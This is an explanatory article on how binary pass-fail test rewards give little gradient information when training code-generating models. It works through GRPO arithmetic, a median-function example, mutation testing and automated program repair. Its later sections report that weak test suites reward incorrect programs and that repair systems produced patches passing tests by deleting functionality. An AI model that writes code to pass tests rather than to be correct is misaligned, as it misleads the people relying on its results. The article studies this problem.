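# Binary Pass-Fail Rewards in Code Generation and Their Lack of Local Gradient Information

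## How a code model is trained on test results

A code-generating language model is a neural network that takes a description of a programming task and writes a program for it. Developers usually train the model first to imitate a very large body of existing text and code. Later, the model writes its own programs, a computer runs them on test cases, and the training procedure adjusts the model according to the results. This later stage is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves from scores on its own attempts. A program usually scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

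### From a prompt to a score

A model writes a program one token (a word, a symbol or a fragment of either) at a time. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws an end marker. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token instead, yields one fixed program. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network that training changes.

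The trainer judges a finished program with a test suite, which is a set of inputs with expected outputs. *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the judging as two functions. One executes the program on an input. The other compares the result with the expected output and returns a verdict of the kind used in programming contests, either "accepted", which counts as a pass, or one of five failures: wrong answer, time limit exceeded, memory limit exceeded, compile error or runtime error.

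Suppose the suite has n tests, and let sₖ(y) be 1 if program y passes test k and 0 if it fails. The definitions that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, use then come to three lines:

- Pass rate: r(y) = (s₁(y) + s₂(y) + … + sₙ(y)) / n
- Binary reward: R(y) = 1 if r(y) = 1, otherwise R(y) = 0
- Pass-rate reward: R(y) = r(y)

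The pass-rate reward is the commonest form of partial credit, meaning any reward that gives some failing programs more than the minimum.

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and there are five tests: the program should return 3 for [3, 1, 2], 5 for [5], 9 for [2, 9, 4], 0 for [0, 0], and −2 for [−4, −2]. A natural first attempt sets `best = 0`, loops through the list, replaces `best` with any larger number, and returns `best` at the end. It passes the first four tests but returns 0 on the fifth, so its pass rate is 0.8 and its binary reward is 0. A program containing only `return 0` passes just the fourth test, so its pass rate is 0.2 and its binary reward is also 0. Changing `best = 0` to `best = xs[0]`, where `xs` is the list, fixes the first program and raises its pass rate and binary reward to 1.

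The binary reward takes very little code to implement. A listing in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) saves the candidate program next to a file of tests, runs a standard Python testing tool with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if the tool reports success and 0.0 otherwise, including on a timeout. Real training runs differ mainly in scale. Programs written by Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, a model for olympiad-style programming, had to pass hundreds of tests per problem on average, within 15 seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory. A program that failed any test or exceeded either limit counted as a failure. A program that passes every test can still be wrong on an input the tests don't cover.

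### Where the gradient stops

Neural networks learn by using gradients. A gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which some quantity changes when that parameter alone changes slightly. An optimizer uses the gradient to move every parameter a small step in the direction that improves the quantity, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Computing the gradient requires smooth operations between the parameters and the quantity, because the chain rule of calculus multiplies the derivatives of those operations.

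Token probabilities change smoothly with the model's parameters, but the steps from running a program to scoring it are not smooth, for two reasons. First, tokens are discrete. No program lies halfway between `best = 0` and `best = xs[0]`, so there is no rate at which the output changes as one turns into the other. Second, each test records only whether the output is correct. On the fifth test above, the answer −3 misses by 1 and the answer 40 misses by 42, but both get the same failing result.

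In their survey *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation*, KC and Morrison (2023) class unit tests and compiler messages as non-differentiable signals. To get a gradient, some researchers built differentiable interpreters, which define a smooth mapping from input and source code to output, so that gradient descent can search for a program directly. KC and Morrison report that these methods solve each problem separately from scratch and do not scale to general languages such as C++ or Python. For ordinary code, training has to proceed without a derivative of the test result.

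### A target for every token, or one number for the program

Supervised training avoids the problem because it doesn't involve running programs. The trainer has a reference program for each task, and at every position the model assigns a probability to the token in the reference. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the sum of −log p(reference token) over all positions, and it is smooth in the parameters.

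Suppose the model has written the start of the list program up to `best =`, and assigns probability 0.6 to `0`, 0.3 to `xs` and 0.1 to everything else. The reference continues with `xs`, so the loss at this position is −ln 0.3, about 1.2. The derivative of the loss with respect to each token's score is the token's probability, with 1 subtracted for the reference token: −0.7 for `xs`, +0.6 for `0`, and +0.1 in total for the rest. A gradient descent step therefore raises the score of `xs` strongly, lowers that of `0` almost as strongly, and slightly lowers the others. Every position in the program provides such a derivative for every token in the vocabulary. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training runs on small budgets, calls this signal dense and contrasts it with the sparse, noisy signal in reinforcement learning.

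Supervised training also has a weakness, because its gradient leads towards one particular text. Starting with `best = float("-inf")` (minus infinity) would also pass all five tests, but the cross-entropy loss lowers its probability because the reference starts differently. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites this mismatch as a reason to use test results in training: token-by-token similarity to a reference correlates very weakly with whether a program works.

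Reinforcement learning scores the programs the model writes, without using a reference solution. The policy is the model's probability distribution over the programs it may write for a given problem. A sample, which many papers call a "rollout", is one program drawn from that distribution. The success probability, p, is the chance that a sample passes every test, and the expected reward is the average reward over samples from the policy. With a binary reward, the expected reward equals p because the average of ones and zeros is the share of ones.

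Each sample receives a single number as its reward, after its last token. That number applies to the whole text, which can be very long if the model reasons before it answers. Fu and colleagues allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens for the one of their two models with the smaller context window. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a model that wrongly answers 21 to an arithmetic problem. Training makes that attempt less likely, but the reward doesn't indicate whether the mistake was in the order of operations or in the arithmetic.

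### How a group of samples becomes an update

Policy gradient methods use these rewards to update the model's parameters. They estimate the gradient of the expected reward from sampled programs and their rewards. To do this, they differentiate the probability the model assigns to each sample, which varies smoothly with the parameters, and don't need to differentiate the reward. The update raises the probability of samples that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly.

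"Well" and "badly" need a standard of comparison. The advantage of a sample is its reward minus a baseline, and a positive advantage makes the sample more likely while a negative one makes it less likely. Earlier systems trained a second network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which draws several samples for the same problem and uses their average. These samples form a group. If rᵢ is the reward of sample i, μ the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation, the advantage is

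Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

and every token in sample i gets this same value.

If two programs in a group of 16, the size that Li and colleagues used, pass every test and the other fourteen do not, the mean reward is 2/16 = 0.125. The standard deviation of ones and zeros with mean μ is √(μ(1 − μ)), which here is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each failing program gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. Each success therefore has a stronger effect on training than each failure, but the advantages sum to zero because 2 × 2.65 and 14 × 0.38 both come to about 5.3. With eight passes and eight failures, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a success gets a larger weight when it is rarer.

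Implementations differ in small ways. Hugging Face's course teaches GRPO with an example of four correct answers out of eight, and gives a standard deviation of 0.53 instead of the 0.5 from the formula above, because it divides by one less than the group size, as statisticians do for a sample. That version would change the values for the group of 16 to about 2.56 and −0.37. Some developers, including Nous Research and Meta (in its report on the Code World Model, *CWM*, 2025), also score a failure as −1 instead of 0. This changes nothing under the GRPO formula, since subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or stretch of the scale.

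*DeepSeekMath* also compares this update with the supervised one. Both sum, over the tokens in a text, the gradient of each token's log-probability multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised training, the text comes from the reference data and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the model generates the text, and the coefficient is the advantage plus a term that keeps the policy near its starting point.

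One number per program can still single out a token if the group contains the right contrast. Suppose all sixteen programs agree up to `best =`, then the fourteen failures continue with `0` and the two successes with `xs[0]`. Over the shared opening, the advantages add up to zero, so they cancel. At the next token, `xs` receives a total weight of about +5.3 and `0` about −5.3, ignoring the adjustments for length that some versions make. Comparing the samples therefore locates the error, though no single reward does. Real samples usually differ in many places at once, most of them irrelevant to the result, and the same advantage applies to all of those places.

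A group may contain no passing program even when the model can sometimes solve the problem. With p = 1/8, the chance that sixteen independent samples all fail is (7/8)¹⁶, about 12 percent. All the rewards are then 0, so the mean μ and every numerator rᵢ − μ are 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so Li and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. All sixteen advantages are therefore 0, and the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update, whether the programs were one token from correct or would not even compile. If the training objective includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, that term may still move the parameters, but it carries no information about the tests.

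A group of samples that all pass also provides no gradient information. Nous Research found that its starting model already solved about 10,000 of its 24,000 training problems in every sample, and concluded that these problems provided no gradient information and could be removed. Removing them does little harm, since the model had nothing left to learn from them by this method. The lack of gradient information is more serious when every sample fails, because the model has yet to learn to solve those problems.

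The pass-rate reward would usually break the tie among sixteen failures, and the resulting update can be surprisingly strong. If two programs pass 90 percent of the tests and the other fourteen pass none, dividing by the standard deviation gives the two partial successes advantages of 2.65, the same as two fully correct programs would have received in their place. Only experiments can show whether such a strong update points towards a correct program.

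### From four levels to two

Code models were trained with partial credit before pass-fail rewards became the usual practice. In 2022, Le and colleagues at Salesforce Research trained CodeRL with four reward levels: −1 for a program that does not compile, −0.6 for one that crashes when run, −0.3 for one that runs but fails any test, and +1 for one that passes them all. These rewards distinguish kinds of failure but not the number of tests failed, so a program that fails one test gets the same −0.3 as one that fails them all. To get a finer signal, they trained a second network to predict the test outcome and used its internal states to score individual tokens.

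The binary reward has since become the usual choice. Li and colleagues call it the conventional approach, and Fu and colleagues call it "the standard sparse reward commonly used in code RL", although they replace it with the square of the fraction of tests passed before the first failure. Others have also kept partial credit. Li and colleagues list MiMo, which weights tests by difficulty, PRIME and CURE, which use pass rates, and DELTA, which starts with pass rates and then switches to the binary reward.

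An optimizer improves a model through small changes, so the choice of reward depends on what information a 0/1 reward contains about the effect of a small change, and on what happens to training where it contains none. The change may be to the text of a program, where altering one index can change the results of many tests and altering another can change none. Or it may be to the model's parameters, where a slight shift in probabilities changes how often the model writes each possible program but not the programs themselves.

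## The median function worked through by hand

The median of a list of numbers is the middle number once the list is in order, or the average of the middle two if the length is even. A correct Python function for it takes six lines:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[n//2]
    return (s[n//2 - 1] + s[n//2]) / 2
```

The function sorts the input into a new list `s` and stores its length as `n`. Python numbers list positions from 0, and `//` divides and drops the remainder, so `n//2` is the middle position in a list of odd length: 1 for a list of three and 2 for a list of five. The fifth line (the odd branch) handles these lists. The last line (the even branch) averages the two middle values, which are at positions 1 and 2 in a list of four and at positions 2 and 3 in a list of six.

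This is the standard way to write the function, and *Average Median*, a page in The Algorithms' public collection of textbook code, uses the same logic. The median is also an established problem for programs that write programs. *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) includes the median of three integers among its 29 introductory exercises. Helmuth and Spector took the problem from IntroClass, a collection of faulty student programs for testing automatic repair tools, and counted a program as a solution only if it passed every test. The ten tests and the faulty programs below are an invented example, small enough to check on paper.

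| Test | Input | Sorted | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | 2 |
| 2 | [9, 4, 7] | [4, 7, 9] | 7 |
| 3 | [5, 8, 1] | [1, 5, 8] | 5 |
| 4 | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | 3 |
| 5 | [10, 2, 8, 6, 4] | [2, 4, 6, 8, 10] | 6 |
| 6 | [7, 1, 9, 3, 5] | [1, 3, 5, 7, 9] | 5 |
| 7 | [4, 1, 3, 2] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2.5 |
| 8 | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2.5 |
| 9 | [8, 2, 6, 4] | [2, 4, 6, 8] | 5 |
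| 10 | [10, 40, 20, 50, 70, 60] | [10, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70] | 45 |

Tests 1 to 6 run the odd branch and tests 7 to 10 run the even branch. No test runs both.

### Five faulty programs

Four of the five faulty programs differ from the correct version by one or two small edits, and the fifth ignores its input and always returns 5. The next table shows each program's output on each test, with a tick where the output equals the median.

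| Test | Correct program | Odd-branch index one too low | First even-branch index one too high | Both index errors | Sorting left out | Always 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 ✓ | 1 | 2 ✓ | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 ✓ | 4 | 7 ✓ | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 ✓ | 1 | 5 ✓ | 1 | 8 | 5 ✓ |
| 4 | 3 ✓ | 2 | 3 ✓ | 2 | 3 ✓ | 5 |
| 5 | 6 ✓ | 4 | 6 ✓ | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 ✓ | 3 | 5 ✓ | 3 | 9 | 5 ✓ |
| 7 | 2.5 ✓ | 2.5 ✓ | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
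| 8 | 2.5 ✓ | 2.5 ✓ | 3 | 3 | 2.5 ✓ | 5 |
| 9 | 5 ✓ | 5 ✓ | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 ✓ |
| 10 | 45 ✓ | 45 ✓ | 50 | 50 | 35 | 5 |
| Tests passed | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Binary reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first faulty program has `s[n//2 - 1]` in the odd branch. It returns the smallest of three numbers and the second smallest of five, which is never the median in the six odd-length lists. The faulty line doesn't run on the four even-length lists, so the program passes all of them.

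In the second program, the even branch reads `(s[n//2] + s[n//2]) / 2`, which averages the upper middle number with itself. All four even-length tests fail and the six odd-length ones pass. The program would be correct for a slightly different task, because it computes the same value as `median_high` in Python's statistics module. Debian's *statistics.rst*, a copy of the module's documentation, defines `median_high` as the middle value of an odd-length list and the larger of the two middle values of an even-length one.

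With both errors in place, the odd-length tests fail for the first reason and the even-length tests for the second, which leaves none.

The program that leaves out the sort has `s = xs` on its second line, so it reads the middle positions of the list in its original order. It passes tests 4 and 8, whose inputs are already sorted, and fails the rest. On test 7, it averages the 1 and the 3 in [4, 1, 3, 2] and returns 2 instead of 2.5. The constant program passes tests 3, 6 and 9 because the median in each is 5.

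All five faulty programs get the same binary reward, so a program that lacks one call to `sorted` scores no better than one that never reads its input. The pass-rate reward gives them different values (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0.2 and 0.3), but these don't correspond to how much each program needs to change. Three of the programs need only one edit to be correct, and they score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2.

### Moving one index

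The closest thing to a small change in a program's text is to move an index by one. Suppose the rest of the program is correct and the odd branch reads `s[n//2 + k]`, where k is the error:

| Shift k | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Binary reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of the outputs in the outer columns is the median. Carleton College's *Index Error* explains that a negative index counts back from the end of a Python list, and that an index beyond the last position raises an error. A shift of −2 gives `s[-1]`, the largest number, on a three-element list and `s[0]`, the smallest, on a five-element list. A shift of +2 gives `s[3]` on a three-element list, which doesn't exist, so the program crashes and fails the test. On a five-element list, the same shift returns the largest number.

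The correct index is one step up from k = −1 and one step down from k = +1. The pass rate is 0.4 in both cases and in the two cases further out, so a learner that could see only this row would have no reason to prefer one direction over the other. The binary reward is equally flat, at 0 in all four cases. At the correct index, the pass rate jumps from 0.4 to 1 and the binary reward from 0 to 1.

This happens because six tests depend on one line, so they all fail until an edit fixes that line, and then they all pass. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help. A suite of sixty odd-length lists and forty even-length ones could give the same 0.4 at every wrong shift. If the suite contained only odd-length lists like these six, the pass rate would be 0 at all four wrong shifts and 1 at the right one, and the two rewards would be identical.

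The pass rate rises at k = −3, even though the index is one step further from the correct one. A three-element list now gives `s[-2]`, its middle element, so tests 1, 2 and 3 pass. The five-element lists give `s[-1]` and still fail. With the four even-length tests, the program passes seven tests, while the program that is off by one passes four. In a group of four samples with shifts of −3, −2, −1 and +1, GRPO would give the first an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Few programmers would write an index three places off, and a trained model probably wouldn't either, but the example shows that a pass rate can have a false peak as well as flat regions, because a wrong index can land on the right element for lists of one particular length.

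The program's outputs show which way the index is off, but the pass-fail results don't. The answer is too small on all six odd-length lists when the index is one too low, and too large on all six when it is one too high. The distances from the correct medians add up to 16 at a shift of −2, 13 at −1, 0 at the correct index and 11 at +1. A score based on these distances would at least improve from −2 to −1, where the pass rate stays the same.

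Helmuth and Spector have scored programs this way in their experiments with genetic programming, a method that evolves programs by random variation and selection. *Detailed Problem Descriptions for General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (2015), the technical report that accompanies the benchmark, lists how they scored each exercise. For most exercises with a numerical answer, they used the distance between the output and the right number, and for most printed text, they used the number of character edits needed to correct it. The choice mattered on at least one exercise, which involved printing a text with a fixed number of words per line. Their system found no solution using edit distance alone, but it found some after they added separate scores for the number of line breaks and the number of words on each line. For the median, though, they scored each test simply as right or wrong.

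### A constant beats a missing sort

The program that always returns 5 passes three tests, and the program without the sort passes two. A pass-rate reward therefore scores the first program higher, even though it is further from correct. A programmer can fix the second by wrapping `xs` in a call to `sorted`, but would have to write the whole function to fix the first.

GRPO enlarges this gap of one test in ten. In a group of two constant programs and two unsorted ones, it turns the 0.1 difference in reward into an advantage of +1 for each constant program and −1 for each unsorted one.

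This ranking depends heavily on the choice of tests. Three of the ten medians are 5, and only two of the inputs are in order. The benchmark's training inputs for the median would give a very different result. According to Helmuth and Spector, they consist of 100 triplets of integers between −100 and 100, ten with all three numbers equal, thirty with two equal and sixty drawn freely. If the order within each triplet is random, the program without the sort would pass roughly 50 triplets and the constant program about one. The program without the sort returns the second number, which is right for all ten of the first kind, about two thirds of the second and about one third of the third.

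However, testing on those triplets is no better for locating an index error. If the odd-branch index is one too low, the program returns the smallest of the three numbers. That is also the median in all ten triplets of equal numbers and in about half of the thirty with one pair, so the program passes about 25 tests. If the index is one too high, the program returns the largest number and also passes about 25, so the pass count is still about the same in either direction. Since every triplet has an odd length, the program with the faulty even branch would pass all 100 tests and earn a binary reward of 1.

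Scoring by distance doesn't rank the two programs reliably either. Over the ten invented tests, the constant program's errors add up to 53 and the unsorted program's to 24.5, which correctly ranks the unsorted program higher. But 40 of the 53 come from test 10, where the median is 45. Without that test, the totals are 13 and 14.5, and the constant program ranks higher again.

Li and colleagues describe a similar reversal in a problem where the task is to compute, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. One program relied on dividing very large integers and passed 84 percent of the tests before it ran out of time. Another passed fewer because of a logical error, so the pass-rate reward favoured the first, although Li and colleagues considered the second more helpful for reaching a correct solution.

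### Two errors that don't overlap

The same median program also gives the best case for partial credit. The two index errors affect different tests, so the pass rate can register the repair of each one separately:

| | Even-branch index wrong | Even-branch index right |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-branch index wrong | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Odd-branch index right | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Let a be 1 if the odd-branch index is right and 0 if it is wrong, and define b the same way for the even branch. The pass rate is then 0.6a + 0.4b, and the binary reward is a × b. Fixing the odd branch always adds 0.6 to the pass rate and fixing the even branch always adds 0.4, so a program that starts with both wrong improves with each repair. The binary reward stays at 0 until both indices are right in the same program, so a learner trained on it gets no credit for fixing only one.

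GRPO can use this difference. For example, a group of four programs might contain two with both errors, one with only the odd-branch index right and one with only the even-branch index right. Under binary rewards, all four have a reward of 0 and an advantage of 0. If the reward is the pass rate, they score 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.4, which gives advantages of about −0.96, −0.96, +1.35 and +0.58. Only the third program has the correct odd-branch index, so that index receives a weight of +1.35, and the wrong one receives a total of −1.35 from the other three programs. Likewise, the correct even-branch index receives +0.58 and the wrong one −0.58. The update therefore favours the right index in both branches, although no program in the group is correct.

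This works because each test runs only one of the two faulty lines. The sort is different, since every test depends on it. Leaving it out of all four programs gives these counts:

| Odd-branch index | Even-branch index | Tests passed with the sort | Tests passed without the sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 2 |
| Right | Right | 10 | 2 |

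Without the sort, repairing an index gains at most one test. The program with all three errors passes test 3 by luck, because it returns the first number in [5, 8, 1], which is the median. Adding the sort, which any correct version of this program needs, lowers the count from 1 to 0, so a learner that began with the sort would lose reward for a correct repair. Fixing the even-branch index first, then adding the sort, then fixing the odd-branch index raises the pass rate at every step, from 1 test to 2, 4 and then 10, though the first repair gains only one test.

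Partial credit can therefore distinguish more programs when the tests in a suite fail separately than when they fail together. Li and colleagues checked how the tests behaved during a training run with the pass-rate reward, because tests that always passed or failed together would have made that reward nearly binary. They excluded groups in which every program had the same pass rate. In the remaining groups, 47.2 percent of the programs passed some tests but not all, and 77.5 percent of the groups contained at least three different pass rates.

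## How single edits change test results in real programs

The median function has only ten tests, and its faulty versions are invented, so it might be an unusual case. Software engineers have also studied larger programs by editing them and rerunning the tests. The best-known method is mutation testing, which measures the quality of a test suite. A tool makes one small change to a working program, such as deleting a statement or replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the suite on the altered program, called a mutant. If any test fails, the suite has detected the mutant. A suite that detects few mutants would probably miss many real errors too.

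Some mutants return the same output as the original for every input, so no test can detect them. For example, swapping the two terms of the sum in the median function's even branch doesn't change the output.

### Edits that change no test result

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) measured how often a program still passes all its tests after a random edit. They used 22 programs: fourteen production programs such as web servers and compression tools, four programs from a collection for testing research, and four sorting algorithms. Each edit copied, deleted or swapped either statements in the source code or instructions in the compiled code. They made at least 200 variants of every program with each kind of edit and counted those that still compiled and passed every test.

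On average, 36.8 percent of the variants did. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2 percent.

Poor tests could explain why some edits change no test result, since an edit may do damage that no test exposes. To guard against this, Schulte and colleagues edited only code that the tests run. They also counted variants that compile to identical optimised code only once. The tests for the sorting algorithms covered every statement and branch, yet 26.7 percent of the edits to those programs changed no test result. The researchers read 35 such variants of bubble sort and found that all of them sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of the printed output, ten changed internal variables in ways that didn't matter, and six did some redundant work.

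The production programs had a higher average, 43.7 percent, but their tests were much less thorough, so some of those edits may well be errors that the tests missed. Still, the results for the sorting programs suggest that at least a fifth to a quarter of such edits are harmless even with good tests.

### Plateaus and cliffs

Every program in that study passed all its tests before the edit, so each would have started with a binary reward of 1. After a single edit, about 37 percent of the edited programs would keep that reward, and the other 63 percent would drop to 0. The programs that keep it form a plateau, where edits change the text but not the reward.

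The plateau can extend a long way. Schulte and colleagues started from another sorting program, applied one random edit after another to the compiled code, and kept only the edits that left the program passing all the tests. They obtained working programs 250 edits away from the original.

A failing program keeps its reward of 0 under every edit except the few that fix everything wrong with it, which is a problem for training. Edits that leave a correct program's reward unchanged do no harm, since any correct program is acceptable.

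In *Designing Better Fitness Functions for Automated Program Repair*, Fast, Le Goues and colleagues (2010) tested whether the pass rate falls gradually with distance from a correct program. They used nullhttpd, a small web server with a known security flaw, and generated forty variants at each distance from 1 to 15 edits away from a working repair. They scored each variant by a weighted count of the tests it passed. Scores varied widely among variants one edit away, and most variants two edits away scored zero.

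The same researchers compared the test results of parent and child programs during automated repair of ten programs, each with at least a hundred tests. On average, a child had the same result as its parent on only 29 percent of the tests. A child could differ from its parent by more than one edit, so this comparison overstates the effect of a single edit. Still, it suggests that many test results often change together, as when a web server crashes on startup and fails every request.

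Fast and colleagues also describe a bug whose repair needs two new function calls, one to acquire a lock and one to release it. Adding only the first is half of the repair, but the program may then wait forever for a lock that nothing releases. It passes the same number of tests as before or fewer, as happened when the missing sort was added to the median program with both index errors.

### Searching for repairs by counting passed tests

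Researchers in automated program repair tested the usefulness of counting passed tests long before anyone trained language models on such counts. In *Current Challenges in Automatic Software Repair*, Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer describe their system, GenProg. It takes a program with a bug, some tests that the program passes and at least one that it fails because of the bug. GenProg then evolves a population of patches, each a list of edits that delete a statement, insert a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replace one statement with another. A patch's score is a weighted count of the tests that the patched program passes, with the initially failing tests usually given more weight. GenProg selects high-scoring patches, recombines them in pairs, adds random edits and repeats the process until a patch passes every test or time runs out.

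If the number of tests passed is a useful guide, evolving patches should work better than trying them at random. In 2014, Qi, Mao and colleagues tested this with RSRepair, which uses random search instead of GenProg's evolutionary search. On 23 of 24 real bugs in seven programs, RSRepair needed fewer candidate patches and fewer test runs than GenProg.

A different group, Qi, Long and colleagues, offered an explanation in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). Most bugs in GenProg's benchmark come with a single failing test. The unpatched program already passes all the others, so a complete repair raises the count by just one test and no partial repair can raise it at all. The evolutionary search therefore has no partial progress to select for. Giving the failing test a larger weight raises the score of a complete repair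 but still gives no credit for a partial one.

GenProg's developers had seen signs of this earlier. Fast and colleagues created 1,772 variants of nullhttpd and measured how far each was from the nearest of fourteen known repairs, mainly by the number of edits needed. A perfect score would have a correlation of 1 with closeness to a repair. GenProg's test count had a correlation of 0.04, and a random score had 0.01. Weighting the tests by regression raised the correlation to 0.43, although the best weights penalized passing the tests that the original program already passed. One possible reason is that the original program is a local optimum, since it passes all of those tests. A score based on conditions that hold inside the running program, such as whether a variable is zero, reached 0.65. These figures come from one program, and the regression needed known repairs.

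The random-search result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because most of the patches were wrong. GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs, but Qi, Long and colleagues found correct patches for only 2. RSRepair's developers had reported fixes for all 24 bugs in its evaluation, and again only 2 had a correct patch. Some of the test scripts checked that the program exited normally but didn't check its output. Even among the 110 GenProg patches that did produce the right outputs on the tests, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. Random search can find a deletion quickly, so the comparison is little evidence of whether test counts could guide a search for a longer repair.

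GenProg's edits may also have been too limited. When Qi, Long and colleagues reran it with stronger tests on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, it produced no patches. Another system could reach correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could build only 3 of those patches, so no score could have guided it to the others.

Two later papers defended evolutionary repair. Yuan and Banzhaf (2017), in *ARJA*, blamed the way GenProg stores its edits. GenProg treats each edit as one unit, so a patch with the right location but the wrong replacement can't pass the location alone to later patches. Their system stores the location, the type of edit and the new code separately. On 224 real bugs in Java programs, it found patches that passed all the tests for 59 bugs, compared with 27 for a Java version of GenProg. At least 18 of its patches were correct, compared with 5. Yuan and Banzhaf also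 changed several other parts of the search, so the gain can't be credited to the new format alone, but the results show that test-guided evolution can do considerably better than GenProg did.

In *A Novel Fitness Function for Automated Program Repair*, de Souza, Le Goues and Camilo-Junior (2018) kept GenProg's search but changed how it scored patches. They first measured the plateaus, where patches have the same score. In a population of forty patches, between 77 and almost 100 percent shared their score with at least one other patch, depending on the program. For student programs that compute the median of three numbers, the figure was 94.5 percent. Some sharing is unavoidable when forty patches have only a handful of possible scores.

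They then added a term based on the values of variables while the program runs. On the median programs, the share of patches with identical scores fell only to 89.3 percent, but the search needed about 31 evaluations to find a patch instead of 165. It succeeded in 75 of 500 runs there, compared with 76 before. Over all nine sets of programs, successful runs rose from 774 to 850 out of 3,210. The finer score therefore improved the search's speed much more than its success rate, at least when success means passing the tests.

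### Programs that language models write

GenProg starts with a program that is almost entirely right, which leaves very little room for partial progress in the number of tests passed. A language model writes the whole program, and its failures are more varied. Li and colleagues recorded a spread of pass rates during training, which confirms that the tests for a problem don't always switch between passing and failing together.

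This limits what the median example can show about training. The pass rate stayed at 0.4 as the odd-branch index moved from one wrong position to the next, but a model doesn't write sixteen programs that differ only in one index. Its samples may use different algorithms or miss different special cases, and so fail on different inputs. The pass rate can still rank programs that differ more widely, even where a single edit leaves it unchanged.

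Li and colleagues' figures come from one model with 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and include groups in which binary rewards could also have provided a signal. For example, a group with one program that passes every test, one that passes half and fourteen that pass none has three different pass rates, but its one success would already produce an update under binary rewards. The share of groups with three or more pass rates, 77.5 percent, therefore doesn't measure how often only partial credit provides a signal.

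More distinct scores also don't guarantee a better ranking. Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which no sample in the group passed every test, and had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, compare each failure with a correct solution. In 318 of the groups, it found both programs that small fixes could probably repair and programs with a fundamentally unsuitable approach. If its labels are right, the pass rate ranked an unsuitable program above every fixable one in 116 of those 318 groups, or 36.5 percent. That error rate is much lower than a correlation of 0.04 would suggest, but still high for a reward.

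### When a program that passes is wrong

All of this assumes that programs that pass every test are correct. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *HARDTESTGEN* that 60 percent of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a public collection of programming problems, are wrong. For CodeContests, another collection, they report that 46 percent of passing programs have the right logic but are too slow for the tests that human problem-setters wrote.

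When a test suite misses some errors, the jump in reward from 0 to 1 doesn't match the boundary between incorrect and correct programs. Some incorrect programs pass the available tests and receive a reward of 1, and the update then makes them more likely, just as it would a correct program.

Slow programs are especially hard to catch with random inputs. He and colleagues give the example of adding up the distances from every point in a tree to its root. A naive program follows each path separately. In a random tree with 100,000 points, the paths are short and the program takes roughly a million steps. If the points form a single chain, it takes about five billion. Only a test with a long chain, or something close to it, would expose the problem.

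To build better suites, He and colleagues had a language model write programs that generate such difficult inputs, and used human solutions to compute the expected outputs. They compared the resulting tests, called HardTests, with those in CodeContests and a third collection, TACO. The comparison used 1,253 contest problems and ten programs per problem from each of several models, with official tests or the contest website's verdict as the standard of correctness. Precision is the share of passing programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that pass. These are the percentages for the hardest problems:

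| Tests | Precision, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Recall, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Precision, GPT-4o | Recall, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 17.8 | 90.0 | 63.3 | 74.8 |
| CodeContests | 10.8 | 100 | 57.7 | 91.6 |
| HardTests | 55.9 | 95.0 | 82.4 | 96.4 |

Fewer than one in five of the smaller model's programs that passed TACO's tests on these problems were correct. The same tests were much more reliable for GPT-4o, probably because a stronger model writes correct programs more often. The 60 percent figure for APPS must likewise depend on the programs being tested, not only on the test suite. TACO's tests also rejected about a quarter of GPT-4o's correct programs. Even with HardTests, 44 percent of the smaller model's passing programs on the hardest problems were wrong.

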